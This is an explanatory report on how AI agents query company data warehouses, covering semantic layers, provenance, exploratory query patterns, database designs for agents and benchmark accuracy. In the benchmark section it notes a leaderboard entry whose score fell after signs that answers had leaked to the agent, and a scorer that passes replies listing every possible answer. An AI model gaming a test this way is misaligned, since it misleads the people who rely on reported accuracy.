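# Data provenance and semantic layers when AI agents query company data

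## What changes when agents, not analysts, query company data

A data warehouse is a database that gathers an organization's records from many systems, such as its web shop, payment processor and customer accounts, so that people can analyze them together. For decades those people were mostly analysts, employees who knew both the database and the business. AI agents now write many of the queries. An agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, including database queries. Whether an agent's answers deserve trust depends heavily on the data system's semantic layer and data provenance. The semantic layer is a set of definitions of business quantities, such as net revenue, that software compiles into database queries. Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, including the people, programs and agents that produced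 it.

### One question, put to an analyst

A sales director asks an analyst for Product X's third-quarter revenue, and the analyst queries the data warehouse.

The warehouse keeps its records in tables. In a table of orders, each row is one order and each column is one attribute of it, such as its date or its amount. The schema is the list of the tables and columns, with their data types and links. In this imaginary company the `orders` table has a product number but no product name, and the names sit in a separate `products` table. The analyst therefore has to match rows from the two tables that share a product number, which is a join. The request itself is in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

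```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount - o.refunded)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN products AS p ON o.product_id = p.product_id
WHERE p.name = 'Product X'
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-08-01'
  AND o.order_date <  '2026-11-01';
```

The warehouse adds up the matching rows and returns the total. The analyst checks it, perhaps against the previous quarter, and writes back, "$3.5 million, net of returns."

In *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI*, Sadalage and Chandrasekaran (2026), two engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks, point out that a person inside a company knows that its revenue figure already excludes returns and that its fiscal year starts in February.

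A product's third-quarter sales figure depends on whether the quarter is calendar or fiscal and whether returns are subtracted. Suppose Product X sold $1.0 million in July, $1.2 million in August, $1.1 million in September and $1.5 million in October, and customers returned $0.1 million worth each month. Sales for the calendar third quarter, July to September, are $3.3 million before returns and $3.0 million after. Sales for the fiscal third quarter, August to October, are $3.8 million before returns and $3.5 million after. All four queries run without an error, and none of the results looks absurd, because both quarters include August and September.

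Questions about real companies' data can be ambiguous too. Snowflake, which sells a data warehouse, reported total revenue of $1.74 billion and "product revenue" of $1.682 billion for the third quarter of its fiscal 2027, which ended on October 31, 2026, according to 金融界's *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese financial site's record of the earnings call. Someone who asks for Snowflake's third-quarter revenue could reasonably mean either figure.

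### The same question, put to an agent

Now the director types the question into a chat window. The language model behind it has no copy of the warehouse, so the surrounding program gives it tools. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on warehouse work, includes three database tools, which list the tables, describe a table, and run a read-only SQL query. Companies often provide such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. For instance, the database company ClickHouse ships an open-source MCP server that lets an agent list databases, inspect tables and run queries, as its *How we’re building a data platform for a new user* explains. The server is read-only by default.

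The agent lists the tables, reads the descriptions of a few likely ones, writes SQL, looks at the result, perhaps repairs the query and tries again, and then answers the director in a sentence. In text-to-SQL, a language model writes a database query directly from a question in ordinary language. An agent does this too, but it can explore the database first and revise the query after seeing the result.

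An agent exploring a company's data finds the schema and whatever metadata exists, which may describe what a table holds, who owns it, how it is made and when it was last updated. If nobody wrote down that `amount` still includes returned goods, no tool call will turn that up, and the agent has to guess. Anthropic uses agents to answer its own employees' data questions. Their most common failure, Anthropic (2026) reports, is that they cannot map a phrase like "revenue for product X" to the one correct table, column and definition, usually because several plausible candidates differ in small ways. TechTarget's *Why enterprise AI depends on the semantic layer* gives the example of a company's customer count, which may mean the public figure, an internally tracked number or the count of active accounts.

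### What the analyst supplied without being asked

Each thing that the analyst brought to the Product X question now has to come from somewhere in the data system.

| The analyst's contribution | In the Product X question | What must supply it to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which table to trust | Finance's `orders` table, not the copy left over from an old project | Metadata that marks the approved table and names its owner |
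| What "revenue" excludes | Returned goods | A metric in the semantic layer: a business quantity with one agreed formula |
| When the fiscal year starts | February, so the third quarter runs from August to October | A dimension in the semantic layer: an attribute, here the fiscal quarter, by which a metric can be filtered or grouped |
| Who may see the figure | The director may; a contractor may not | Access control that takes account of who is asking |
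| Doubt about an odd result | A total far below last quarter's prompts a check that October's orders have loaded | Checks on quality and freshness before the agent reads the data |
| An explanation afterwards | The analyst can say next month how the number came about | Data lineage and a trace of the agent's steps |

The semantic layer handles the second and third rows by compiling the revenue query from an agreed definition. The other rows need different mechanisms.

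An analyst asked for a figure that the requester should not see will decline or check with a manager. Many programs, however, log in to a database with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. An agent that does this can access any data the account can, no matter who is asking. The alternative is delegated access, in which the agent acts with the permissions of the person it serves.

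To explain an agent's answer, the data system needs two records. Data lineage shows which tables and transformations went into a table or figure. A trace lists the agent's steps in time order, including its queries, their results and its actions.

An analyst's doubt about odd results is the hardest thing to replace. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran base their whole argument on the claim that a person double-checks data that feels wrong, while an agent confidently acts on it. They don't measure this, and the claim is overstated because a company can build some of this checking into an agent. Anthropic has a second agent challenge the assumptions behind a draft answer, which raised accuracy on its internal tests by 6% but made answers take 72% longer. Simple rules can also catch some odd results. *QueryGPT* (Johnson, Busch and Khune, 2024) describes a tool at the ride-hailing company Uber that sometimes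 filtered trips on the status "Finished" when the database used "Completed". The query ran but returned nothing, which software can flag.

A reviewing agent may detect a missing filter, but if a total is slightly too low because the last week of October never reached the warehouse, the agent cannot detect the gap unless the system records when the last load succeeded. Freshness checks are meant to catch such gaps. Freshness is how closely stored data matches its source now, and engineers often approximate it by the time since the last successful load. A data contract is a broader, machine-checked statement of the structure, quality and freshness that a dataset must have.

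Analysts also misread data, and some of what they knew about the tables was surely out of date. But they usually had colleagues who might object.

### Answering, reporting and acting

How much losing the analyst matters depends on how the company then uses the figure. The total harm from a wrong figure is roughly the harm from each use, times the number of uses before someone notices the error, plus the work of undoing them.

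When an agent answers a person, the figure is usually used once, and someone reads it before making any decision. A director who knows the product may well ask why $3.3 million looks low. This protection is limited because such agents are meant to serve people who don't know the tables, and Anthropic warns that a company cannot count on those users to validate an answer. Anthropic says it has no robust solution for wrong answers that look plausible and that nobody questions. It requires a human to sign off on anything bound for its leadership.

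When an agent reports on a schedule, nobody has asked a question, so nobody has an expectation to check the result against. The same mistake goes to everyone on the list with every run, and the figure looks steady because readers compare it with last week's, which was wrong in the same way. Companies already run agents of roughly this kind. 金融界 reports that the food company Kraft Heinz used a Snowflake product to build one that continuously monitors what consumers say about its brands and its competitors', work that used to take weeks.

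An agent can act on a query result without anyone reading it. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran imagine a pricing agent on the day after a product's price rose from $49.99 to $59.99. Because its data source has not refreshed, the agent quotes the old price, and the company loses $10 on every unit sold until someone notices, which adds up to $5,000 after 500 sales. Every step the agent took was correct given the data it read. In their other scenario, a bank's agent takes about 30 seconds to approve a $2.4 million letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller. Even a single mistake there could be expensive and perhaps impossible to reverse.

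These cases are invented, but researchers now test agents on similar work. In *Argo-Bench*, the agent's tasks include filing forecasts and proposing operating policies as program code, as well as reporting figures.

Volume makes this worse, because an error rate that is tolerable in a chat window would be ruinous for an agent that makes many decisions a day. Anthropic puts the accuracy of its own data agents at about 95%, or one wrong answer in twenty. Someone who reads twenty answers a week might catch the wrong one. At that error rate, an agent that made 1,000 pricing decisions a day would get about 50 of them wrong.

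### How much of the querying agents do

In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) mistakenly write that Uber's QueryGPT handles over 1.2 million interactive queries per month, citing it and an internal data agent at OpenAI as signs of heavy investment by companies. In the original account, from September 2024, 1.2 million is the approximate monthly total for Uber's entire data platform. Johnson and colleagues state that QueryGPT itself was in limited release, with about 300 daily users, who would have had to average more than 130 queries each per day to reach that total. QueryGPT also left more to people than today's agents do. It proposed the tables, the user confirmed or changed them, and it then produced SQL with an explanation.

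The most direct comparison of agents with people comes from MotherDuck, a cloud database company, and covers its own customers. In September 2026, MotherDuck's *Agents Don’t Query Like Humans Do* reported that agents had run 29 times as many queries as humans in the latest month, up from 16 times one month earlier and 6 times two months earlier. Agents had first overtaken humans in February 2026.

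The 29-to-1 ratio gives agents about 97% of the queries compared. It counts only human queries written in MotherDuck's own web interface and agent queries sent through its MCP server, so it excludes dashboards and scheduled jobs, which also query a warehouse. The median agent query scanned 7,000 rows, compared with 200,000 for the median human query, and many agent queries only read table schemas. An analyst who already knows the tables can skip that reading, so agents' share of the questions people wanted answered must be smaller than 97%, by an unknown amount.

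Anthropic stated in June 2026 that Claude handles 95% of the company's business analytics queries, which is closer to a count of questions. The figure comes from one company reporting on its own product, and its staff are unusually keen on agents.

The larger vendors' figures mostly measure adoption. On its December 2, 2026 call, Snowflake said that 32% of its users use CoCo, its agent for building software and data pipelines. 金融界 reports that more than 8,500 accounts have CoWork, Snowflake's agent for business staff, including over 2,700 added that quarter, and that people who came to Snowflake only through CoWork made up 21% of user growth, up from 5% a quarter earlier. These figures count people and accounts, so a user who tries an agent once counts as much as one who relies on it all day.

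Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of Snowflake's main rival, Databricks, told CNBC in June 2026 that agents "are generating way more queries" (*Databricks sales growth tops 80%, but margin are shrinking*), without saying what share of queries come from agents. The often-cited 80% figure from Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) is the share of databases that agents created, which is weak evidence of who queries them. SiliconANGLE (2026), covering the report, cautioned that Databricks' customer data cannot be projected statistically to enterprises as a whole.

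Researchers still predict, rather than report, that agents will dominate the work of data systems. The forecast goes back to Liu and colleagues' *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, from September 2025. The same month, ClickHouse's *One step closer to Agentic Analytics* described a approaching time when agents would be primary consumers of analytics databases. *A Query Engine for the Agents* repeated the projection in May 2026, citing figures from the database company Neon, where agents made 20 times as many database branches (working copies) as humans and 50 times as many rollbacks to an earlier state. These figures count branches and rollbacks, not queries. In *Data Agents* (2026), Li and Luo proposed a panel for database researchers on whether autonomous data agents are achievable at all.

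Agents are already the main consumers of data inside Anthropic and, compared with people typing queries by hand, among MotherDuck's customers. For company data in general, this is still an expectation. The figures behind it come from single companies, most of which sell databases or agents, and they measure different things.

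## How agents explore a database

An agent new to a database doesn't know which tables matter, so it sends many exploratory queries to learn what the database holds, both before and while it forms an answer. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Shu Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, named this behavior agentic speculation. They reason that an agent lacks an analyst's familiarity with the data but can make up for it by trying far more things than a person would have the patience for. *Towards Effective Orchestration of AI x DB Workloads* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which agents probe the data, check the results and refine their plan.

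### From table names to a full query

For the Product X question, the queries might run like this:

```sql
-- Look at the tables and a few rows
SELECT table_name FROM information_schema.tables;
SELECT * FROM orders LIMIT 5;

-- Check the values in particular columns
SELECT MAX(order_date), MAX(refunded) FROM orders;

-- Try part of the query
SELECT product_id FROM products WHERE name = 'Product X';

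-- Try all of it
SELECT SUM(amount - refunded) FROM orders
WHERE product_id = 417
  AND order_date >= '2026-08-01' AND order_date < '2026-11-01';
```

Only the last query answers the director's question. The first reads the database's catalog of its tables, and the second returns five sample rows. The third gives the date of the latest order, a clue to whether October's data has loaded, and shows whether any order has a refund. The fourth confirms that the product exists under that name and gives its number, here 417.

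Agents need to look at rows because table names can mislead. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how many sales activities each account has. The database has a table called `ActivityHistory`, but it is a log of changes, and the activities are stored in `Task` and `Event`. An agent that went by names alone would count changes instead of activities.

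Exploration can also end in a bad guess. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (Giurgiu and Nidd, 2025), a paper from IBM, describes a hypothetical agent that looks for unusual delivery delays. The agent finds a `shipments` table, reads five rows, guesses that the delay is the actual delivery time minus the estimated one, and averages this by region. If the averages hardly vary, the agent revises its hypothesis and may try another table. This test is unreliable because similar averages may just mean that nothing unusual happened.

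### How many queries, and of what kind

The Berkeley researchers studied real exploration by recording OpenAI's o3 model on 22 tasks, twice each. Every task needed data from two separate databases, such as customer records in one and the same customers' upvotes in the other, so no single query could answer it. About half of the 44 traces ended in a correct answer. The researchers labeled each action by hand. They then collected another 44 traces with a human expert's hint in the prompt, such as which column held the relevant information.

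| Activity | Mean queries per trace, no hints | Mean queries per trace, with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at tables | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| Checking specific columns | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Trying part of the query | 4.28 | 2.71 |
| Trying the whole query | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| All SQL queries | 12.67 | 10.38 |

Without hints, more than half of the agents' queries only explored the database. Agents tend to look at tables early in a trace and run complete queries late, but these activities overlap throughout. In *Towards Agent-First Data Systems*, a talk on the same work, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues add that agents go back to exploring when an attempted solution fails.

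Hints cut the total by 18%. The sample is small, and the paper reports neither a margin of error nor whether the agents with hints were right more often. The model is also old, since OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

Ma and colleagues tested newer models on similar multi-database questions and found that they queried nearly as much as the earlier models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged between 9.2 and 10.3 database queries per question. On the question that required the most queries from each model, they averaged between 14 and 38.5. Exploratory calls made up 51% of GPT-5.5's tool calls, 39% of Claude's and 22% of Gemini's.

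Hints mattered much less in this test. Removing them changed the number of tool calls by about one per question, and the number fell for two of the three agents. Also removing the database descriptions added three to nine calls, though accuracy never changed by more than five percentage points. The Berkeley hints pointed to the right data, while the hints in this test mostly warned of flaws in it.

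A warning can rightly make an agent work harder, so a low query count is poor evidence that an answer is correct. In one dataset on government spending, a column needed for a join was corrupt. Claude made 53.5 tool calls per attempt to work around the damage when it had the warning. Without the warning, it made 39.4, never noticed the problem and answered wrongly.

### Many attempts at one question

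The other Berkeley case study tested whether repeated attempts help. It used BIRD, a public set of text-to-SQL questions, with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In one setup, up to 50 agents attempted each question independently, and another agent picked one of their solutions. In the other, a single agent kept querying until it judged its answer satisfactory.

More attempts raised the success rate by between 14% and 70% in relative terms. Success ran from roughly 55% to 70% with parallel attempts and from roughly 35% to 55% with successive ones. The models tested were small ones from 2024 with plenty of room to improve, so stronger models may gain less. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the best agent was right 57% of the time on a single attempt, and at least one of its five attempts was right on 70% of questions. A company would benefit from the extra attempts only if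 it had a way to identify the right one.

The 50 attempts also repeated much of the same work. A database turns each query into a plan, a tree of operations such as reading a table, filtering its rows and joining it to another. The researchers split the plans for each question into sub-plans and found that often less than 10% to 20% of them were distinct. In principle, the database could run each distinct sub-plan only once. But overlap is to be expected when the same model attempts the same question 50 times, and the figure doesn't measure how much work different employees' questions have in common.

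### The load and cost of one question

Suppose an agent needs ten queries for the Product X question. MotherDuck found a median gap of 4 seconds between an agent's queries, against 60 seconds for a person's, so the ten would arrive within about 40 seconds. At the median of 7,000 rows each, they would scan 70,000 rows, about a third of what one median human query scans. Agents also send some large queries, which the median doesn't reflect, but the typical burden comes less from the volume of data than from the number of queries, their bunching and the fixed overhead of each one. A warehouse suits this pattern badly if it takes several seconds to start even a tiny query, or if it keeps running and billing between bursts.

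The Berkeley paper's figure of hundreds or thousands of requests per second from one agent is theoretical. Ma and colleagues' agents made parallel calls in fewer than 10% of their turns, although Gemini once made 100 at once. Giurgiu and Nidd warn that hundreds of simultaneous probes could queue for access to the database's catalog of tables, but they did not measure this.

Making 520 attempts with each language model also cost Ma and colleagues $294 for Gemini (about $0.57 per attempt), $484 for GPT-5.5 ($0.93) and $705 for Claude ($1.36). Around a third of each bill came from a single dataset of software vulnerabilities, because the agents loaded large amounts of its text into the model's context.

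A company that used the 50-attempt method at these rates would send about 500 queries and pay $28 to $68 in model fees to answer one question. That might be reasonable before a bank commits $2.4 million, but hardly for a sales director's casual question.

Simple limits help control runaway costs. Ma and colleagues stopped any tool call after 600 seconds and wrote results longer than 10,000 characters to a file to keep them from filling the model's context. Capping the number of queries is riskier. In the government spending dataset, a cap of 40 calls would have stopped Claude partway through the work the corrupt column required.

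### A database redesigned for agents

The Berkeley researchers propose changing the database instead, starting with the query. SQL cannot express why someone wants a result or how exact it must be, so a database computes every query in full. An agent would instead send a probe, which combines one or more SQL queries with a brief. The brief is a few plain sentences describing the agent's goal, phase of work and required accuracy. An agent comparing sales on the two US coasts could ask for figures from any two states on each coast and let the database choose the states.

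The database would then decide how much work to do. It might estimate results from a sample while the agent is exploring, and compute exact results when the agent is forming its answer. The aim is to minimize the time spent on the whole task, and an estimate that is too rough can add time by leading the agent to run several follow-up queries.

The database would return advice with the result. If a query found nothing because it filtered on "CA" where the column spells out "California", the database would report the mismatch. Such a hint would have helped Uber's QueryGPT when it filtered on the wrong trip status. Before running a demanding query, the database would also estimate the resources needed and might suggest a narrower query.

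The database would run shared sub-plans once and reuse the results. A memory store would keep information from earlier probes, such as how a column marks missing values.

For agents that change data, the proposal adds low-overhead branches, which are working copies that share all unchanged data with the original database. An agent that must find a new crew for a delayed flight could try each option in its own branch, making dozens of updates in each, without changing the real schedule until a person chose one.

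Giurgiu and Nidd's Agent-Centric Data Fabric would put similar functions in a layer above several databases. It scores how closely the agent's request *q* resembles a summary *d* of each data source, and turns the scores into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,d_i)/\vartheta)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,d_j)/\vartheta)}$$

The layer sends test queries in proportion to these weights. If two sources score 0.8 and 0.6, a ϑ of 0.1 gives the first 88% of the weight, while a ϑ of 1 gives it only 55%. A small ϑ therefore saves queries but risks neglecting the right source when its summary is poor. The fabric would also fetch data that agents will probably request next, reuse cached results for requests with a similar meaning, and return partial results once enough sources agree. The paper presents a vision for the system and reports no measurements.

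### What researchers have built and measured

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested database branching by simulating five kinds of agent work on Neon, Dolt, Xata, TigerData and ordinary PostgreSQL. No system completed all five within two hours. One workload was Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out actions, estimates where each would lead and follows the promising ones, for example to decide which warehouse should ship each order. Neon finished 33 of the search's 1,000 steps, and Dolt finished 170.

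The two systems failed for opposite reasons. Neon gives each branch its own computing resources, which keeps queries fast. But creating a branch took 25 times as long as on Dolt, switching between branches took up to 1,500 times as long, and the hosted service allows only 20 live branches. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but its reads ran 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated.

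Database transactions, the usual way to undo a change, are a weak substitute for branching because they cannot keep several alternatives available for comparison. PostgreSQL's transactions supported only the two workloads that discard each branch immediately after testing it.

The workloads are predicted rather than recorded from real agents, and some are extreme, with 1,000 branches open at once. The test covers databases that handle day-to-day transactions and leaves out the branching features of analytical systems, so it provides little evidence about a read-only agent in a data warehouse.

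An agent that also works in Python needs more than a database branch, even a perfect one. Ang, Huang and colleagues point out in their paper on data environments that the Python process may still hold the old list of columns after the agent switches branches. Their prototype, Checkpoint-lite, therefore saves the surrounding state too. In preliminary tests, it saved 1 GB of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool.

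Sharing computation has produced large speedups, though in work other than ordinary business questions. *stratum* (Phani, Strauss and Schelter, 2026) merges batches of machine-learning pipelines written by agents into one optimized plan, which made a large search up to 16.6 times faster in early experiments. *Workload-Aware Caching for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) stores intermediate results, so two requests that differ only in their dates can share the rest of the work. This cut waiting time by up to 64.7% compared with no cache.

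### When a rough or remembered result misleads

Agents rely on rough results whenever they judge a column by a few rows. If 8% of orders have a refund, five random rows will contain no refund about two times in three (0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66). An agent might conclude that the company doesn't use the `refunded` column and report revenue of $3.8 million instead of $3.5 million. `LIMIT 5` is worse than a random sample because it returns whichever rows the database reaches first.

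An approximate total has a similar weakness. A figure of $3.5 million, give or take 10%, covers $3.15 million to $3.85 million. That range includes fiscal-quarter sales before and after returns, and calendar-quarter sales before returns. The estimate can show that Product X sells in the millions, but not which definition of revenue a table follows. If the agent loses track of the margin of error between steps, it may later report the estimate as exact.

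A cache that matches requests by meaning might wrongly serve the same answer for "Product X revenue, calendar third quarter" and "Product X revenue, fiscal third quarter", which differ by one word. Giurgiu and Nidd list stale and unintended reuse among their unsolved problems. They also have no settled way to handle cases where data from a slow source contradicts a partial result the agent has already received. By then, an agent with permission to act may have changed a price based on the partial result.

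Remembered facts also go out of date. The Berkeley paper gives a hypothetical example of a memory store with a note that all sales data is in three tables. If someone later adds more sales tables, every agent that relies on the note returns a total that is too low.

*SpecHop* (2026) describes a safer way to use a cache, applied so far to web search and document retrieval. The agent treats the cached answer as a guess and keeps working while the real query runs to check it. With a cache holding a quarter of a Wikipedia index, this cut the time for web search tasks by 36%. The method doesn't reduce the load on the source, because the real query still runs every time.

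## How often agents answer data questions wrongly, and why

A misleading sample or an outdated cache entry rarely stops an agent's work. The final query still runs, and the number it returns looks like any other number. Both of these queries for Product X's third-quarter revenue are wrong:

```sql
-- Fails: the orders table has no column called product_name
SELECT SUM(amount - refunded) FROM orders
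WHERE product_name = 'Product X'
  AND order_date >= '2026-08-01' AND order_date < '2026-11-01';

-- Runs, but counts an order once for each parcel
SELECT SUM(o.amount - o.refunded)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN shipments AS s ON s.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.product_id = 417
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-08-01' AND o.order_date < '2026-11-01';
```

The database rejects the first query with an error message, which the agent can use to repair it. The second runs without an error but double-counts any order sent in two parcels, because the `shipments` table has one row per parcel. If a tenth of the revenue comes from such orders, the query returns $3.85 million instead of $3.5 million.

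### How tests score an answer

In a text-to-SQL test, each question has a reference query written by a person. The scoring program runs the reference query and the model's query on the same database and compares the results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which the results match, even if the queries are written differently.

Agents reply in sentences, so Ma and colleagues wrote a separate checking program for each question in their Data Agent Benchmark. Each program checks whether the reply contains the correct answer, allowing some tolerance for numbers and small differences in names. A reply passes even if it also contains wrong answers, so an agent that listed all four possible revenue figures for Product X would pass.

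The same agent can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Pass@1 is the fraction of questions answered correctly on the first attempt, averaged over repeated trials, as EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark* defines it. More generally, if an agent makes *n* attempts at a question and *c* are correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The subtracted fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n*, are all wrong. An agent that is right on two of five attempts has a pass@1 of 40%, a pass@2 of 70% and a pass@5 of 100%. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for a director who asks a question once.

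### The Data Agent Benchmark

To find out what makes real questions hard, Ma and colleagues spent about two months interviewing six enterprises that were building data agents and analyzing their answers. The companies came from technology, finance, food services, e-commerce, online software and healthcare. Four difficulties recurred:

- One question may need data from several databases, which may use different query languages.
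- The same customer or product may have differently written identifiers in different databases.
- Some of the data may sit in free text, such as a software version mentioned in a support ticket.
- The question may depend on knowledge that the data doesn't contain.

One company that sells project-management software kept its customer records in one database, its invoices in a second and its sales opportunities in Salesforce. Matching customers across them could require recognizing that "International Business Machines" and "IBM" were the same firm. The company also had its own definition of a deal "at risk", which covered both opportunities with less than a 50% chance of success that were due to close within 30 days and accounts with billing problems or falling usage.

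The enterprises' data was private, so the researchers built the benchmark from public data and damaged it to resemble what they had seen. In a dataset of book reviews, they gave the book identifier different names and formats in the two tables that shared it. They also deleted the publication date column and had a language model write the dates into sentences. In the government spending data, they swapped look-alike characters, such as 0 and O, in the award numbers. An award of $1.5 million might appear as "1.5M", "one million five hundred thousand dollars" or "$1,050,000 + $450,000".

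The resulting set has 104 questions on 17 datasets across four database systems (PostgreSQL, MongoDB, SQLite and DuckDB). About 73% of the questions require repairing identifiers, 84% extracting values from text, and 62% outside knowledge. The correct answers come from the data before it was damaged.

Each agent made five attempts at every question. GPT-5.5 scored a pass@1 of 57%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. Accuracy varied widely by subject. GPT-5.5 was always right about stock indexes and local businesses, but right only 18% of the time about software vulnerabilities. None of the three agents ever answered a patent question correctly.

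The ranking depends partly on how the scores are averaged. The headline scores give each dataset equal weight, whether it has two questions or thirteen. Weighting each question equally, using the published scores for each dataset, gives GPT-5.5 about 55%, Claude 50% and Gemini 48%, which reverses the order of Claude and Gemini. The models also ran in different harnesses (the programs that supply a model with tools and run its loop of steps), so the scores reflect the harness as well as the model.

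The researchers aimed for questions hard enough to separate good agents from bad ones, but not so hard that every agent would fail. They also excluded questions without a single correct answer, such as why sales are falling. A 43% error rate on this benchmark is therefore not an estimate of how often the same agent would be wrong about a particular company's data.

### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all three. The benchmark drew 29 submissions in its first five months. One proposed entry, *SCRIBE (Actioneer)* (Suraj-gameramp, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.7 and originally reported a score of 83.87%. The benchmark's maintainers found signs that answers had leaked to the agent, and the score fell to 71.99% after the entry's developers reran the affected questions. The entry was tested on an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 54 questions on 12 datasets, so even the corrected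 score isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 57%.

The best recent result on a real company's warehouse is similar. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) tested models on 201 questions about ClickHouse's own data, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 76.6%. The full run cost $52 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 11 points lower. ClickHouse sells the kind of database being tested, but it released the test program so that other companies could run it on their own warehouses.

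Letting a model think for longer doesn't reliably help. Hex, a start-up that sells data agents, tested recent models on DataBench, a set of 100 analysis tasks about a fictional retailer. Claude Fable 5 was the only model that did not do worse at high-effort settings.

Anthropic reports about 95% accuracy for its own data agents, far above all of these figures. Each company chose its own questions and prepared its own data, so the gap can't be attributed to the models.

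### Where the wrong answers come from

Ma and colleagues read 30 failed attempts at the book questions and used them to define categories of failure. They then had GPT-5 sort 196 failed attempts from all the datasets, and later had GPT-5.4 sort them again.

| What went wrong | Example | Share according to GPT-5 | Share according to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | Code meant to find a publication year picks up part of the book's ISBN | 57% | 44% |
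| Wrong plan | The agent averages each book's average rating instead of the individual ratings | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | The agent looks for a book's language in the wrong column | 11% | 13% |
| No attempt | The agent refuses without calling a tool | 1% | 1% |

The mistake with averages is easy to make. If one book has a single rating of 5 and another has 99 ratings of 4, the average of the two books' averages is 4.5, but the average of all 100 ratings is 4.01. Both calculations run, and either result could be described as the average rating.

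Many of the implementation failures involved text. Agents nearly always extracted values with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching characters. One pattern, written to find "MALE" in cancer patients' records, also matched "FEMALE" and so mislabeled patients. In the patent data, dates took forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and no agent wrote a pattern that covered them all. A company that keeps its dates and amounts in proper columns should see fewer such failures.

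The exact percentages are not very reliable. A human reviewer checked 30 of GPT-5's classifications and agreed fully with 20, partly with three and not at all with seven. The two models' classifications also divided failures differently between planning and implementation, though in both the agent had seldom chosen the wrong data.

That finding seems to contradict Anthropic's experience, where the most common failure was picking the wrong table, column or definition. But the benchmark gave agents little opportunity to pick the wrong table, because 15 of its 17 datasets have between two and six tables, and the agents had descriptions of them. For example, the datasets had no old project's copy of finance's `orders` table that an agent could mistake for the original.

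### What hints and table descriptions changed

Removing the hints, or both the hints and the table descriptions, changed accuracy by at most five points. One typical hint was that two differently named columns identified the same books.

| Agent | Descriptions and hints | Descriptions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 50% | 43% |

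Two agents did slightly better without hints, but differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

The hints applied to a whole dataset, and some did harm when they were irrelevant to the question. On one question about customer records, an agent found the right answer but rejected it and reported a different one, because a hint had warned about damaged identifiers. The damage didn't affect that question. Without the hints, the agent answered it correctly on two of five attempts.

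This benchmark doesn't show that agents can do without business definitions. Some of the outside knowledge it tests is in textbooks, such as the rule that stock volatility should be calculated from prices adjusted for splits and dividends. A model may well have learned that rule in training, but it can't have learned there that a particular company's fiscal year starts in February. Several questions also include the definition they depend on, and those definitions stayed in place when the researchers removed the hints. For example, a question about government projects explains how to calculate "accumulated total funding", and one about customer service defines a transfer between agents.

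Older results on BIRD, the set of text-to-SQL questions, show that the right note can help a lot. Many BIRD questions come with a note that gives the outside knowledge they require. On the leaderboard in BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, ChatGPT scored 39.3% with the notes and 26.8% without them in 2023, and a system from IBM scored 67.9% with them and 57.1% without them in 2024. Current models presumably need such notes less when the knowledge is public. Each BIRD note is written for its question, which may explain why the notes helped more than a general file of warnings. Tests that compare agents with and without a semantic layer examine company definitions more directly.

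### Text-to-SQL scores and their faulty answer keys

Scores on text-to-SQL leaderboards are higher. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* gives the leading BIRD scores from June 2026. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* ranks systems on Spider 2.0-Snow, a set of 547 questions about databases hosted on Snowflake. The Spider 2.0-Snow scores here are from May 2026.

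| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Gemini-SQL2 (Google) | 80.0% |
| BIRD | GPT-5.5 | about 72.8% |
| BIRD | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 70.9% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Native mini | 90.3% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | AT&T and RelationalAI's system | 86.3% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | ByteDance's ByteBrain-Agent | 84.1% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | XLANG Lab's basic agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% |

The last row shows how much the score depends on the program around the model. An agent from the Chinese company Meituan scored 61.4% with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

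All these scores depend on the reference answers being right, and often they aren't. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's public development set, and found errors in 263 (52.8%). It also checked the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose reference SQL was public and found errors in 76 (62.8%). An AI agent flagged suspicious examples, and people made every final decision.

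One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The accompanying note equates this range with "K-12", and the reference query uses the K-12 enrollment column, which includes kindergarten. An agent that correctly left out kindergartners could therefore be marked wrong.

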